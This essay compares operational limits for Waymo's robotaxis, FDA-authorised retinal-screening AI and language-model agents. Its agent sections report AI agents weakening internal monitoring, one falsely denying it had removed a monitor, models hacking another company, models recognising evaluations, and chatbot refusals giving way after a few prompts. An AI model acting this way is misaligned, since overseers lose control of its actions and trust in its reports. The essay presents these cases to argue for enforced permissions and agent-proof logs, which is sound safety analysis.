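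The new rules, which the DMV finalised on 28 April 2026, allow it to restrict part of a service. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists four kinds of restriction:

- fewer vehicles in a given area
- a smaller operational design domain (ODD), for example by area, road type or weather
- shorter operating hours
- a test driver or support worker in the vehicle

If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", it can impose a restriction immediately. The company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

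The DMV used this power on 11 November. In a statement quoted in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, it cited "recurring incursions" into zones where workers and equipment are present, despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The order covers commercial service and driverless testing on freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its service on ordinary streets continues.

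A targeted restriction makes it easier for a regulator to act early. A regulator that can only close a service or do nothing may wait for a serious injury before acting. The DMV used its new power within a week of incidents that, by Waymo's account, involved no injuries or collisions.

The rules are much less exact about how a restriction ends. The company submits data describing how it has addressed the problem, and the DMV lifts the restriction once it is satisfied, without applying a numerical test. By contrast, a company that wants to add a new type of road to the permit for its cars must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" a company must avoid, so even in this case the final decision depends on judgement.

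### Limits that a map can enforce

"No freeways" is a much wider limit than the incidents seem to justify, since the cars got into trouble only around roadworks and police. A narrower limit, such as "no active construction zones", would keep nearly all of the service, but it would remove the danger only if the car recognised construction zones. Failure to recognise them was one of the suspected causes, so the car could break the new limit in the same places where it broke the old one.

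A map can enforce the wider limit. The route-planning software leaves out every freeway, so a car never reaches the ramp and doesn't have to recognise anything there. Engineers can check this before a trip by requesting thousands of routes and confirming that none uses a freeway. After the trip, they can compare the cars' position logs with the map.

Between the two is a limit based on a list of planned closures:

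| Limit | What the car needs | How it fails | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeways | A map and its own position | The map or position is wrong | Every freeway trip |
| No freeways with planned roadworks | A map, its position and a current list of closures | A crew starts early, moves or isn't on the list | Trips that would pass the listed works |
| No active construction zones | The ability to recognise cones, signs and workers | The car doesn't recognise them | Short detours |

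Waymo's first repair in April seems to have been closest to the middle row. The Phoenix roadworks were planned in advance, and Waymo responded by improving the cars' awareness of freeway closures. A month later, the lists, whatever they contained by then, did not keep seven cars from driving between cones in the Bay Area.

California requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their ODD. The manufacturer can support this for "no freeways" with a map and a route planner, but for "no active construction zones" it would in effect be promising that its cars always recognise one. The DMV's conditions for lifting the restriction avoid this problem by treating construction zones and emergency vehicles as situations *within* the ODD, which the cars must detect and respond to safely. That seems right, because no driver can use freeways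 regularly without meeting roadworks. It is also consistent with the French transport ministry's advice to keep hazards out of the ODD's definition.

Some limits that depend on short-lived events can still be sent to the car as a map. Under the new rules, emergency officials in California can send a company the boundaries of an area to avoid, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or stay out within two minutes. A person at the scene recognises the emergency, so the car only has to compare its position with a boundary. Road crews could in principle close lanes to driverless cars in the same way, but if a crew forgot to send the message, the cars would again depend on their own perception.

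### What the freeway ban costs

The ban mostly affects riders on longer trips. For illustration, if a car averages 90 km/h on a freeway and 35 km/h on city streets, a 20 km trip takes 13 minutes by freeway and 34 minutes without it. Engadget notes that the ban could change the routes, length and price of rides compared with Uber or Lyft.

The freeway suspension especially affects airport trips. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman, who welcomed the DMV's order, calls airport access "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock". Riders can still reach San Francisco's airport on ordinary streets, but the trip is slow.

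The ban may also move some risk elsewhere. A car that avoids the freeway passes more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, though at lower speeds. A rider who doesn't want the slower Waymo trip may take the freeway with a human driver instead. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, even counting roadworks, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

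Waymo's case rests largely on that comparison with human drivers. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over its driverless miles. It calls the recent episodes "largely isolated incidents" and says it provides more than half a million trips a week. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

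This record is good evidence about the service as a whole. It supports the DMV's decision to leave ordinary streets open, because closing the entire service would probably have put many riders into cars with a worse record. It provides very little evidence about construction zones, which make up a small part of all driving.

Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over a distance in which Waymo's cars have 5. Suppose also that 0.1% of that distance is beside active freeway roadworks, where human drivers crash at their usual rate and so would have 0.1 crashes. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous there as human drivers, they would have 1 crash there. Their total would rise from 5 to about 6, and Waymo could still report 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

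The record also leaves out near misses. Waymo says the cars that entered the closure on Route 101 hit nothing, so they did not add to its crash count, even though workers might have been standing in the lane. Waymo also built up much of its record before it offered freeway service. The California State Assembly counts 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, all before public freeway rides began that November.

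Waymo would need to compare its freeway crash rate with that of human drivers on the same roads to defend its use of freeways. To defend its handling of roadworks, it would need to know how many active work zones its cars had passed and how many they had entered.

### Setting the evidence for a return

The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Neither the rules nor the DMV's public statement specifies how much evidence is enough. If the two agreed on a figure before the tests, Waymo would know what it had to achieve and the DMV could more easily refuse a weak result.

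The figure should be given in construction zones, because miles are a poor measure of experience with them. If a car meets one active zone every 100 miles, the 25,000 test miles required for a new road type would include only 250 zones. By the 3/n rule, driving through all 250 without an incursion supports an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate per zone. A fleet that drove through 100 zones a day could still have more than one incursion a day. If the test covered 3,000 zones without an incursion, the bound would fall to 0.1%, or one incursion every ten days for the same fleet.

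Even these calculations are too optimistic if many of the trips counted pass the same zone. The 16 incursions described in Waymo's filing and the DMV's statement happened on only four days, with seven on one day and five on another. One confusing arrangement of cones may mislead every car that passes it. If so, a hundred successful trips past one well-marked closure are little more than one test. The trips counted should therefore cover different layouts, times of day and weather.

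The company should also report every test attempt. If cars enter one zone in 1,000, they have about a 5% chance of driving past 3,000 zones without entering any. A company that tries five times, making only trivial changes that leave the cars no safer, has a better than one in five chance of passing the test at least once.

Waymo and the DMV could agree on conditions like these, with invented figures:

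- Replay: in simulation, the new software handles all 16 known incursions and the Interstate 280 incident correctly.
- Road tests: with a specialist at the wheel, the cars pass 3,000 different active closures. If the specialist has to intervene to keep a car out, that counts as a failure.
- Police and emergency vehicles: the cars pass a separate set of staged tests, since ordinary driving would provide too few examples.
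- First stage: driverless cars return with a reduced fleet, and only at hours when few closures are in place.
- Single incursion: if one car enters a closure, Waymo closes that stretch to the whole fleet within two minutes.
- Return of the limit: a second incursion within 90 days takes all driverless cars off freeways again, without a new investigation.

The staged return is necessary because the road tests alone can't show that the failure rate is low enough. It would fit the California rules, which already allow restrictions on fleet size and hours. A clock can enforce a limit on hours as reliably as a map can enforce a limit on roads. After a first car enters a closure, the rule for a single incursion could keep the next six from following it.

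## Limits on use in medical AI

Most limits on medical AI concern who the patient is and what staff do with the result, and the software often cannot check either. A driverless taxi can use a map to stay off freeways, but medical software may have no way to tell whether a patient has had an eye disease before.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for stated *indications for use*, which specify details of its intended use such as the disease, the patients and often the equipment. The rest of the label adds warnings and contraindications (circumstances in which nobody should use the device). The label can also limit the setting, the user and the device's role in the decision.

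| Limit | How software could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Measure focus, exposure and field of view | A sharp image of the wrong patient |
| Scanner or camera model | Read the model from the image file | A badly adjusted machine |
| Age | Compare the date of birth with the minimum | A date that staff typed wrongly |
| No earlier diagnosis | Search the patient's records | A diagnosis from another clinic |
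| Trained user | Require a personal login | A colleague who borrows the login |
| "To assist, not replace, the clinician" | Record whether the clinician opened the image | Whether the clinician formed an independent opinion |

The limits on image quality, camera model and patient age are the easiest to check, because the evidence is in the image file or one field of the patient's record. The other limits depend on what people remember, report and do.

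A hospital can sometimes enforce the clinician's role by how it organises the work. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a workflow from UK studies in which people grade every case the software flags and review a proportion of those it clears. No positive finding is then final until a person has graded the case, however busy the staff are. But a grader who has already seen the software's answer may simply agree with it.

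### The label of IDx-DR, line by line

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. "Autonomous" means no clinician has to interpret the photographs.

The table separates the indications in the current label from the maker, Digital Diagnostics (*Indications for Use*), into parts. The evidence comes from the trial that supported the FDA's decision, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

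| Indication | Who or what checks it | What the trial covered |
|---|---|---|
| Use by health care providers | The seller, since US law requires a physician's order | Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes, after four hours of training |
| Automatic detection of more than mild diabetic retinopathy | The software, which reports only whether it detected this | 198 people with the disease and 621 without it |
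| Adults aged 22 or older | Staff, from the date of birth | People aged 22 to 84 |
| Diagnosed with diabetes | Staff, from medical records | People who met standard diagnostic criteria |
| No earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy | Staff, from records or by asking the patient | People with no such history |
| Images from a Topcon NW400 camera | Staff, whom the label tells not to submit other images | That camera at every site |

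The indications do not name a setting, but Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes the labelling as intended for primary care clinics. All ten trial sites were in primary care.

The age limit shows why limits are better stated in numbers than in words. The indications in the FDA's summary refer only to "adults", which most clinics would take to include an 18-year-old, while the maker's label specifies 22. For devices, the FDA counts patients as paediatric until they turn 22, as Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) explain in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. They examined the indications of 948 AI devices on the FDA's list and found that 565 did not mention age, which left clinics with no age limit to enforce. Another 224 used only broad terms such as "adult patients", and just 156 gave an age in numbers.

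The limit on earlier diagnoses is harder to apply because a patient may have forgotten a diagnosis, or another clinic may hold the record. The label is also inconsistent. Its contraindications include severe and proliferative retinopathy, but not mild retinopathy. An earlier diagnosis of mild retinopathy therefore puts a patient outside the indications, but that diagnosis is not a contraindication, so staff who read only the contraindications would test the patient.

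A negative result can be less reliable for people with an earlier diagnosis, even if the software works equally well on them. Suppose 60% of them have more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of trial participants. At the trial's accuracy, about 17% of their negative results would be wrong, compared with 4% in the trial.

The label also lists contraindications that depend on asking the patient, such as blurred vision, floaters and pregnancy. It warns that the device detects no other disease. In the trial, the software did not flag 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The maker had not designed it to find glaucoma, so this was not an error. But a patient with glaucoma who hears "nothing detected" may conclude that their eyes are healthy and skip the examination that would have found it.

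### What the trial showed within the limits

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people in 2017. Clinic staff took two photographs of each eye, and the software showed within seconds whether the images were good enough. After three failed attempts, staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and could try three more times. A certified photographer then took more detailed images with another camera, and three expert readers graded the photographs without seeing the software's result.

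Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 173 of the 198 cases of more than mild retinopathy (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people without it (90%). Of its 238 positive results, 73% were correct.

The trial paper presents 85% as the target for detection, but the formal test only had to rule out a rate of 75% or less. The 95% interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial comfortably passed that test but did not establish that the true rate is above 85%. IDx, the original maker, funded the trial, although an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from the results.

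The software enforces its limit on image quality by withholding a result. It withheld results for 33 of the 852 people whom the experts could grade, about 4%. Ten of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy, so staff could not treat a rejected image as a sign of health. The label's instructions are to retest these patients or refer them to an eye specialist.

That 4% depended on eye drops, which nearly a quarter of patients needed before the software could give a result. A clinic that skipped the drops could have a far higher rejection rate with the same software and camera. In a study reported by The Hospitalist, software could not grade 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care clinics, where medical assistants took them. Screening was more successful in eye clinics, which had a trained photographer.

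### Google's system in Thai clinics

Google's field study in Thailand shows that a strictly enforced limit can have drawbacks. Over eight months, researchers regularly visited 11 clinics that were using the company's retinal screening system. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the work. Beede (2020) describes the study in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, and the research paper is Beede, Baylor and colleagues' *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

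Google's system could identify signs of retinopathy in eye photographs with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. The usual process of having a specialist elsewhere examine the photographs could take up to ten weeks. But Google had designed the system to reject low-quality images, and nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

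The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That was difficult for people who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images that they thought showed no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing them. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload each photograph. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

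Such a limit could take up a lot of specialist time. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and aimed to screen 60% of the patients each year. If a fifth of those 2.7 million people needed a specialist because of a rejected image, each specialist would have roughly 2,700 extra appointments a year. The true number could differ considerably, because the study's one-fifth figure is for images rather than patients.

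The researchers first changed what happened after the software rejected an image. Eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, and patients no longer received an automatic referral. Beede reports that this helped to avoid unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. Google could have reduced the rejections by accepting worse images, but some of those might have hidden signs of disease. Changing the follow-up seems the better first response, because it kept the software within its limit and made rejections less burdensome for patients.

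The study did find benefits. Nurses could act on a positive result immediately, and Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the tool. But images were also rejected outside the 11 clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a deep-learning system at nine Thai primary care sites, where 8% to 39% of images were rejected, according to Retinal Physician. An average across sites would have hidden the clinics where the system was least usable.

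### Performance in a different setting

A device can also perform differently in another setting, even if every image is good enough. Retinal Physician describes a 2025 evaluation of eight retinal screening systems authorised for sale in Europe. Researchers ran them on images from 201,438 consecutive routine screening visits in north-east London. The screening programme supplied the images, so the makers could not choose easy cases.

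| Measure | Lowest of the eight | Highest of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases needing referral that the system detected | 83.7% | 98.7% |
| Share of proliferative retinopathy, an advanced form, that it detected | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Share of visits with no visible retinopathy that it flagged anyway | 4.3% | 61.4% |

Out of 1,000 visits by people with no visible retinopathy, one system would send 43 to a human grader and another would send 614. Each system's results typically varied by less than 2% between patient groups, such as those defined by age or ethnicity. The choice of system affected results far more than the patient group did, so a hospital can't use evidence about one product to support the use of another, even if their labels are similar.

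The evaluation measured accuracy in a routine programme, not how often clinics ignore a label. It also used an established service that dilates patients' pupils before photographing them, so its results may not apply to a hurried clinic with poor lighting. An earlier comparison of seven algorithms at two US Veterans Affairs centres found detection rates from 51% to 86%. Those figures are hard to compare directly with the London ones because the patients, images and reference standards differed.

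Estimating what share of a medical device's patients fall outside its indications requires someone to count them. The maker of LumineticsCore is well placed to do this because, according to the FDA's summary, the system sends every examination to a central server and logs it. The server could require a date of birth and an answer about earlier diagnoses, and withhold a result if either fell outside the label. This check would still depend on honest answers, but the company could count the refusals and compare a sample of answers with medical records.

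It may also have a financial reason to do so. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR, rather than the clinician, takes on contractual liability for the system, an arrangement the paper calls exceptional. It also cites the manufacturer's report that the system is in more than 1,000 clinics, too many for the manufacturer to supervise in person.

### What the FDA asks of the manufacturer

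When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created binding "special controls" for retinal diagnostic software. Several connect the evidence to the intended use. The manufacturer must test performance under the expected conditions of use and measure how much results vary with the user and the camera. It must also provide training and test whether the training works. The label must describe the patients and clinics in the trial and warn against using the device to screen for other diseases.

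The controls are much weaker on monitoring after release. They do not require the manufacturer to keep measuring accuracy in ordinary clinics or to count use outside the indications. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a patient with a false negative result may have no symptoms until much later, and by then nobody may connect the loss of vision with the test. A manufacturer could learn more by arranging specialist examinations for a random sample of patients with negative results.

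The controls require a protocol for planned changes that defines how large a technical change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under IDx's protocol, the company must make a new submission to the FDA before it can sell a device with a change of that size.

A later software update was slightly more accurate on the patients it graded but left more patients without a result. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the new version detected 87.7% of cases, up from 87.4%, and correctly cleared 90.1% of people without the disease, up from 89.5%. The share of patients who received a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%.

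The company needed a larger study to change the camera. It enrolled new patients at eight primary care sites in 2023 for a version that works with a handheld camera, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The handheld camera takes one image of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina, so the original trial could not show how well the software would work with it. Other makers have authorisation for several cameras. Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0* lists two Canon models and the Topcon NW400 in a rival system's indications.

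The FDA has also developed a more general approach called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in advance, along with the tests they must pass, and can then make them without a new submission each time. Zapotoczny and colleagues report that the agency has issued broad guidance on AI devices and final recommendations on this kind of repeated updating. The approach works best when the patients and purpose stay the same. A plan to retrain the software can specify a fixed test set and a minimum score, but extending the device to children would need evidence from children.

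### When clinicians go beyond the label

US law generally lets doctors use an authorised device on patients outside its indications. This is called off-label use, and it is common with drugs. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (2025) analysed about 1.6 million US prescriptions and classed 25% as off-label under a broad reading of the indications and 44% under a narrow one. The share counted as off-label therefore depends heavily on how the reader interprets the label, just as the share counted as outside the trucks' rain limit depended on how the two reviewers interpreted that limit.

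The case for allowing off-label use of AI devices is similar, though these figures do not show how often clinicians do it. A trial can't include every kind of patient, and the alternative may be no test at all. For example, LumineticsCore's label excludes a 19-year-old with diabetes, but if that patient lives far from an eye specialist and is unlikely to make the journey, a doctor might reasonably decide that an imperfect test is better than none. Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial in which every young person offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist.

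That is strong evidence that on-the-spot testing solves the attendance problem. It does not show how accurate the software is in young eyes, where there is some reason to expect a difference. In the IDx-DR trial, the software wrongly flagged fewer people over 65 than younger people. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is probably because younger retinas often have a shiny surface layer, which the software can mistake for a sign of disease. A 19-year-old might therefore be more likely to get a false alarm. A doctor who knows this can explain that a positive result is only a reason for a proper examination. The risk of a false negative is harder to judge, because the trial included nobody under 22.

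Doctors are also less likely to notice when an autonomous test fails than when many drugs do. If a drug doesn't relieve a patient's pain, the patient can tell the doctor, who can change the prescription. But a primary care doctor who receives a wrong "not detected" result sees nothing unusual, and may not be able to read the photograph. Clinical judgement can help the doctor decide whether the patient should have the test, but it does little to catch the software's mistakes.

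Off-label use also weakens what the manufacturer can claim about the device in service. Suppose 10% of the people with retinopathy tested at clinics are outside the indications, and nobody knows the software's detection rate for them. If the software detects 87.4% of cases in everyone else, its overall detection rate could be from 79% to 89%. The manufacturer can still defend the 87.4% figure for patients within the label, but a hospital can't assume it applies to all of its patients.

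A clinic can keep the benefit of off-label judgement and reduce this uncertainty by recording each case. The record should give the reason for the exception and mark the result as off-label. Where possible, the clinic should also arrange a specialist examination, whatever the software reports. If enough clinics did this for patients aged 18 to 21, the manufacturer would have a basis for designing a trial in that age group and asking the FDA to lower the minimum age.

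## Limits on use in language models and AI agents

LumineticsCore accepts eye photographs from one model of camera and reports on one disease. A general-purpose language model accepts any text, and its maker can't list everything people will use it for. A small wholesaler might use one to draft letters in March, check invoices in June and, once it has a login, issue refunds in September. Even if the model hasn't changed, by September it could lose the company money in ways that nobody tested in March.

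Requests also have no measurable property, comparable to rain rate for weather, that shows whether they are within the limits. An out-of-distribution detector, which flags unusual inputs, helps little because people can make a forbidden request in ordinary words.

Limits are even harder to set for an AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails, running programs or changing records. Its surroundings include everything those tools can reach, so they grow whenever somebody gives it a new tool or password, and they can extend well beyond the company that runs it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

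Companies use three main kinds of limit on these systems:

| | Usage policy | Stated deployment conditions | Technical permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | What people may ask for | The interface, safeguards and users that the developer's safety claims cover | The files, accounts, tools and money an agent can use |
| What is specific | Some named forbidden uses | The model version and some safeguards | Exact records, amounts and times |
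| What someone can monitor | The text of requests, but rarely their purpose | Which safeguards ran, if the provider records it | Every action that passes through a controlled gateway |
| Who enforces it | The provider | The provider, and companies that build products on the model | The organisation that runs the agent |

### Usage policies

*AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares the election rules of leading AI companies but does not test how well the rules work. Anthropic's prohibited uses of its model, Claude, include automated campaign messages, personalised targeting and synthetic video. OpenAI prohibits "scaled" campaign content but lets campaigns use its tools for work that a person directs.

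The word "scaled" is as vague as "heavy rain" unless a number defines it. A volunteer who asks for 30 versions of a leaflet, one for each street, might or might not be exceeding the limit. It is also often impossible to tell the purpose of a request from its wording, since a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda and a campaign preparing propaganda could send the same words.

Providers can still sample conversations and estimate how many break the rules. Financial Express' *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed 250,000 US conversations in September 2026 and found that about 0.002% violated its election policies. That is about five conversations, so the true share could plausibly be from under 0.001% to nearly 0.005%. Any violations the analysis missed would raise it further. The sample also seems to come from Anthropic's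 consumer app, whereas a campaign sending automated messages would more likely connect its own software to the model.

Providers enforce these policies by training models to refuse, filtering requests and closing accounts. Refusals do not always last. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for. All five declined at first, but four produced lists of candidates within a few prompts. It is hard to say whether this crossed a limit, because the lists matched candidates to views the user had already stated. One reviewer might call them recommendations and another facts about the candidates.

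### Deployment conditions in system cards

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and which safeguards they applied. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the card for two recent OpenAI models, both of which OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability and released with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. The case for releasing these models therefore applies only with those safeguards in place.

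Test results can also come from conditions that customers never encounter. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they temporarily gave each other access with relaxed filters, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Both stressed that the results did not accurately reflect how their commercial products behave. Relaxing the filters helps show what a model itself will do, but the filters then need separate tests.

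If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use, even when the interface, safeguards and users are the same. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did.

### The dispute over election answers

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, there was a public argument about whether a test of AI answers to voters' questions had used the right interface. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) was testing seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and errors in 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. NPR reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. For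 example, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active, because IFPG did part of its research through the developer interface, which lets software send questions to the model directly. IFPG said it had separately compared Claude's answers through that interface with those on the website and found them similar.

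The testers' reply answers the general objection well, but it does not establish how often Claude's website misled voters. "Comparable" results could still differ on registration deadlines if most of the compared questions were about something else. Anthropic announced on 14 October that Claude would start giving official voting information later that month, so some of the October answers may predate that safeguard. The website also showed a banner linking to a voting resource, which a test of the answer's text alone would miss, although the banner would not correct a wrong deadline in the answer. Measuring how often the website misled voters would require asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and recording which safeguards ran each time.

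Meta had made a similar objection in February 2024. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* describes how testers found serious errors in Llama 2's answers to election questions, and Meta responded that the model was for developers and that its public chatbot mostly directed people to official sources.

The objection is fair when somebody uses results from the developer interface to criticise a consumer product. But the developer interface is also a product, which other companies use to build chatbots. Their users get only the safeguards that are active in that interface or that those companies add. If election safeguards work only on the provider's own website, the provider should list which ones are active on each interface, so that a company building a voting guide knows which ones it has to add.

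### Permissions and the agents that weakened their monitoring

Technical permissions are much easier to check than written instructions, because software can compare an attempted action with a list. A permission corresponds to a lockout in the ranking of enforcement means used for cars, and a written instruction corresponds to text in a manual. Instructions are also less reliable in agents, which may work on one task for hours. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained them to do better.

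An agent can also remember an instruction but misjudge what it covers. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks earlier that month. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent then wrongly told the user it had not removed a monitor.

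OpenAI did not class the incidents among its most severe. It suggested that they might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but said that it had no satisfying explanation and was testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Two cases cannot show how common the behaviour is or what causes it. The cause matters less for designing a limit than the agents' ability to change the monitoring. An agent without permission to edit a monitor cannot do so, even if it misreads an instruction. Some coding jobs require changes to monitoring software, and a person can approve those one at a time.

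The false denial also shows that an agent's account of its work cannot replace a log. Separate software has to keep the log, and the agent must not be able to alter it.

### Rewriting a vague instruction

A company might tell an agent to "help manage the billing system". The instruction doesn't specify whether managing includes giving refunds, which customers it covers or when the job ends, so two managers reviewing the agent's work could disagree about whether an action was allowed.

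*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) offers a useful template, written for agents that run computer networks. It defines an agent's authority by five things: the tools it may use, the evidence it must collect, the checks it cannot bypass, the arrangements for introducing, undoing and auditing changes, and its budgets. It also separates tools that read, tools that propose and tools that execute. An agent that can only read and propose is an adviser, and it gains operational autonomy when somebody gives it a tool that executes.

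With invented figures, the billing instruction could become:

- Records: the agent may read invoices, payments and contact details for UK business customers. It cannot read card numbers or payroll.
- Actions: it may draft invoices, send a reminder when a payment is 14 days late, and credit a customer's account. Messages may go only to the address already on the account.
- Evidence: every credit must refer to an open complaint and an existing invoice.
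- Spending cap: credits may not exceed £50 each, £100 per customer in any 30 days, or £500 altogether in any 24 hours.
- Approval: a named member of staff must approve larger credits, payments to a bank account, changes to bank details and messages to more than 20 customers. Each approval covers one exact action and lapses after 24 hours.
- Undoing: a credit takes effect after two hours, and staff can cancel it until then.
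- Expiry: access ends after 30 days, or earlier if the company changes the model behind the agent.
- Log: separate software records every attempted action, including the ones it blocks. If it cannot write to the log, it blocks the action.
- Default: the agent may do nothing else. In particular, it may not change the log, the monitoring or its own permissions.
- Owner: the finance director owns the limit and approves any change to it.

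A gateway, a program between the agent and the billing system, should apply these rules and store the password. The agent can then reach the billing system only through the gateway.

The total cap matters more than the cap on each credit. An agent that issued a £50 credit every ten seconds would give away £18,000 an hour without breaking the £50 rule. The total cap of £500 in any 24 hours limits losses from credits issued without approval to £15,000 over the 30 days, even if every credit were wrong. The wording "in any 24 hours" prevents the agent from spending £500 just before midnight and another £500 just after, which a cap per calendar day would allow.

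Approvals work only if people have time to consider them. If the agent sends 200 requests a day and each takes a minute to review, the reviewer needs more than three hours a day and will probably start approving requests without reading them. The finance director could raise the approval threshold for small, reversible actions so that staff have time to review changes to bank details.

### The judgement that remains

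The rewritten limit still leaves the agent a lot to decide. The agent has to judge whether a complaint is justified, whether £20 or £40 would be fair, whether two similar names belong to the same customer, and how to word a reminder to a recently bereaved customer. It also decides when to ask for help with something it is allowed to do alone.

The gateway cannot determine whether a £40 credit was deserved, so the company also needs evidence about the agent's judgement. Finance staff can provide it by checking a random sample of credits. If they check 300 and find none wrong, the 3/n rule supports an error rate below 1%, provided later work resembles the sample.

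A list like this makes an agent less useful at first, because agents are meant to deal with things nobody listed. But after a month, the finance director can use the log of blocked actions to see which permissions would have helped and which requests were mistakes. An agent that starts with full access produces no such log, so the company learns about the agent's mistakes when customers report them.

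### An operational design domain for agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose giving language-model agents an operational design domain (ODD) like a vehicle's. The ODD forms the middle of three layers of checks. Each layer makes an assumption and, if it holds, guarantees something with a stated probability:

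| Layer | When it checks | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the agent observes its surroundings | An authorised person made the request | The plan reflects the request, goes only to authorised places and breaks no policy or ethical rule |
| Operational | Once sensors have described the surroundings, and then during the task | The user layer's guarantee holds | The agent acts only inside its ODD, and has less freedom when conditions get worse |
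| Functional | Continuously, while the agent moves | The agent is inside its ODD and below its speed limit | It hits nothing, limits its force, and corrects itself or stops after a violation |

Their ODD covers the physical layout, what the sensors can detect, and circumstances such as the time of day. Unlike a typical driving ODD, it also covers authorisation and social rules such as privacy. An "autonomy envelope" within the ODD sets how independently the agent may act, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint.

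In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot in a care home to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. The user layer rejects any plan that leaves out the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer then blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there, and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still inside the ODD, so the robot may use it at limited speed. When a resident steps into the corridor, the functional layer makes the robot wait. In Room 18, somebody has moved the furniture, so the functional layer sends an updated map to the layer above.

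In the example, the robot can physically enter Room 15, and the limit depends on whether it is allowed to. Most limits on software agents also depend on permission.

### How strong the argument for three layers is

Bensalem and colleagues argue that an adequate design needs at least three separate checks, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Somebody has to authorise the plan before the robot acts, because a physical action may be impossible to undo. Nobody knows whether Room 15 is in use until the robot or another system checks, and nobody can confirm that a movement is safe until it begins.

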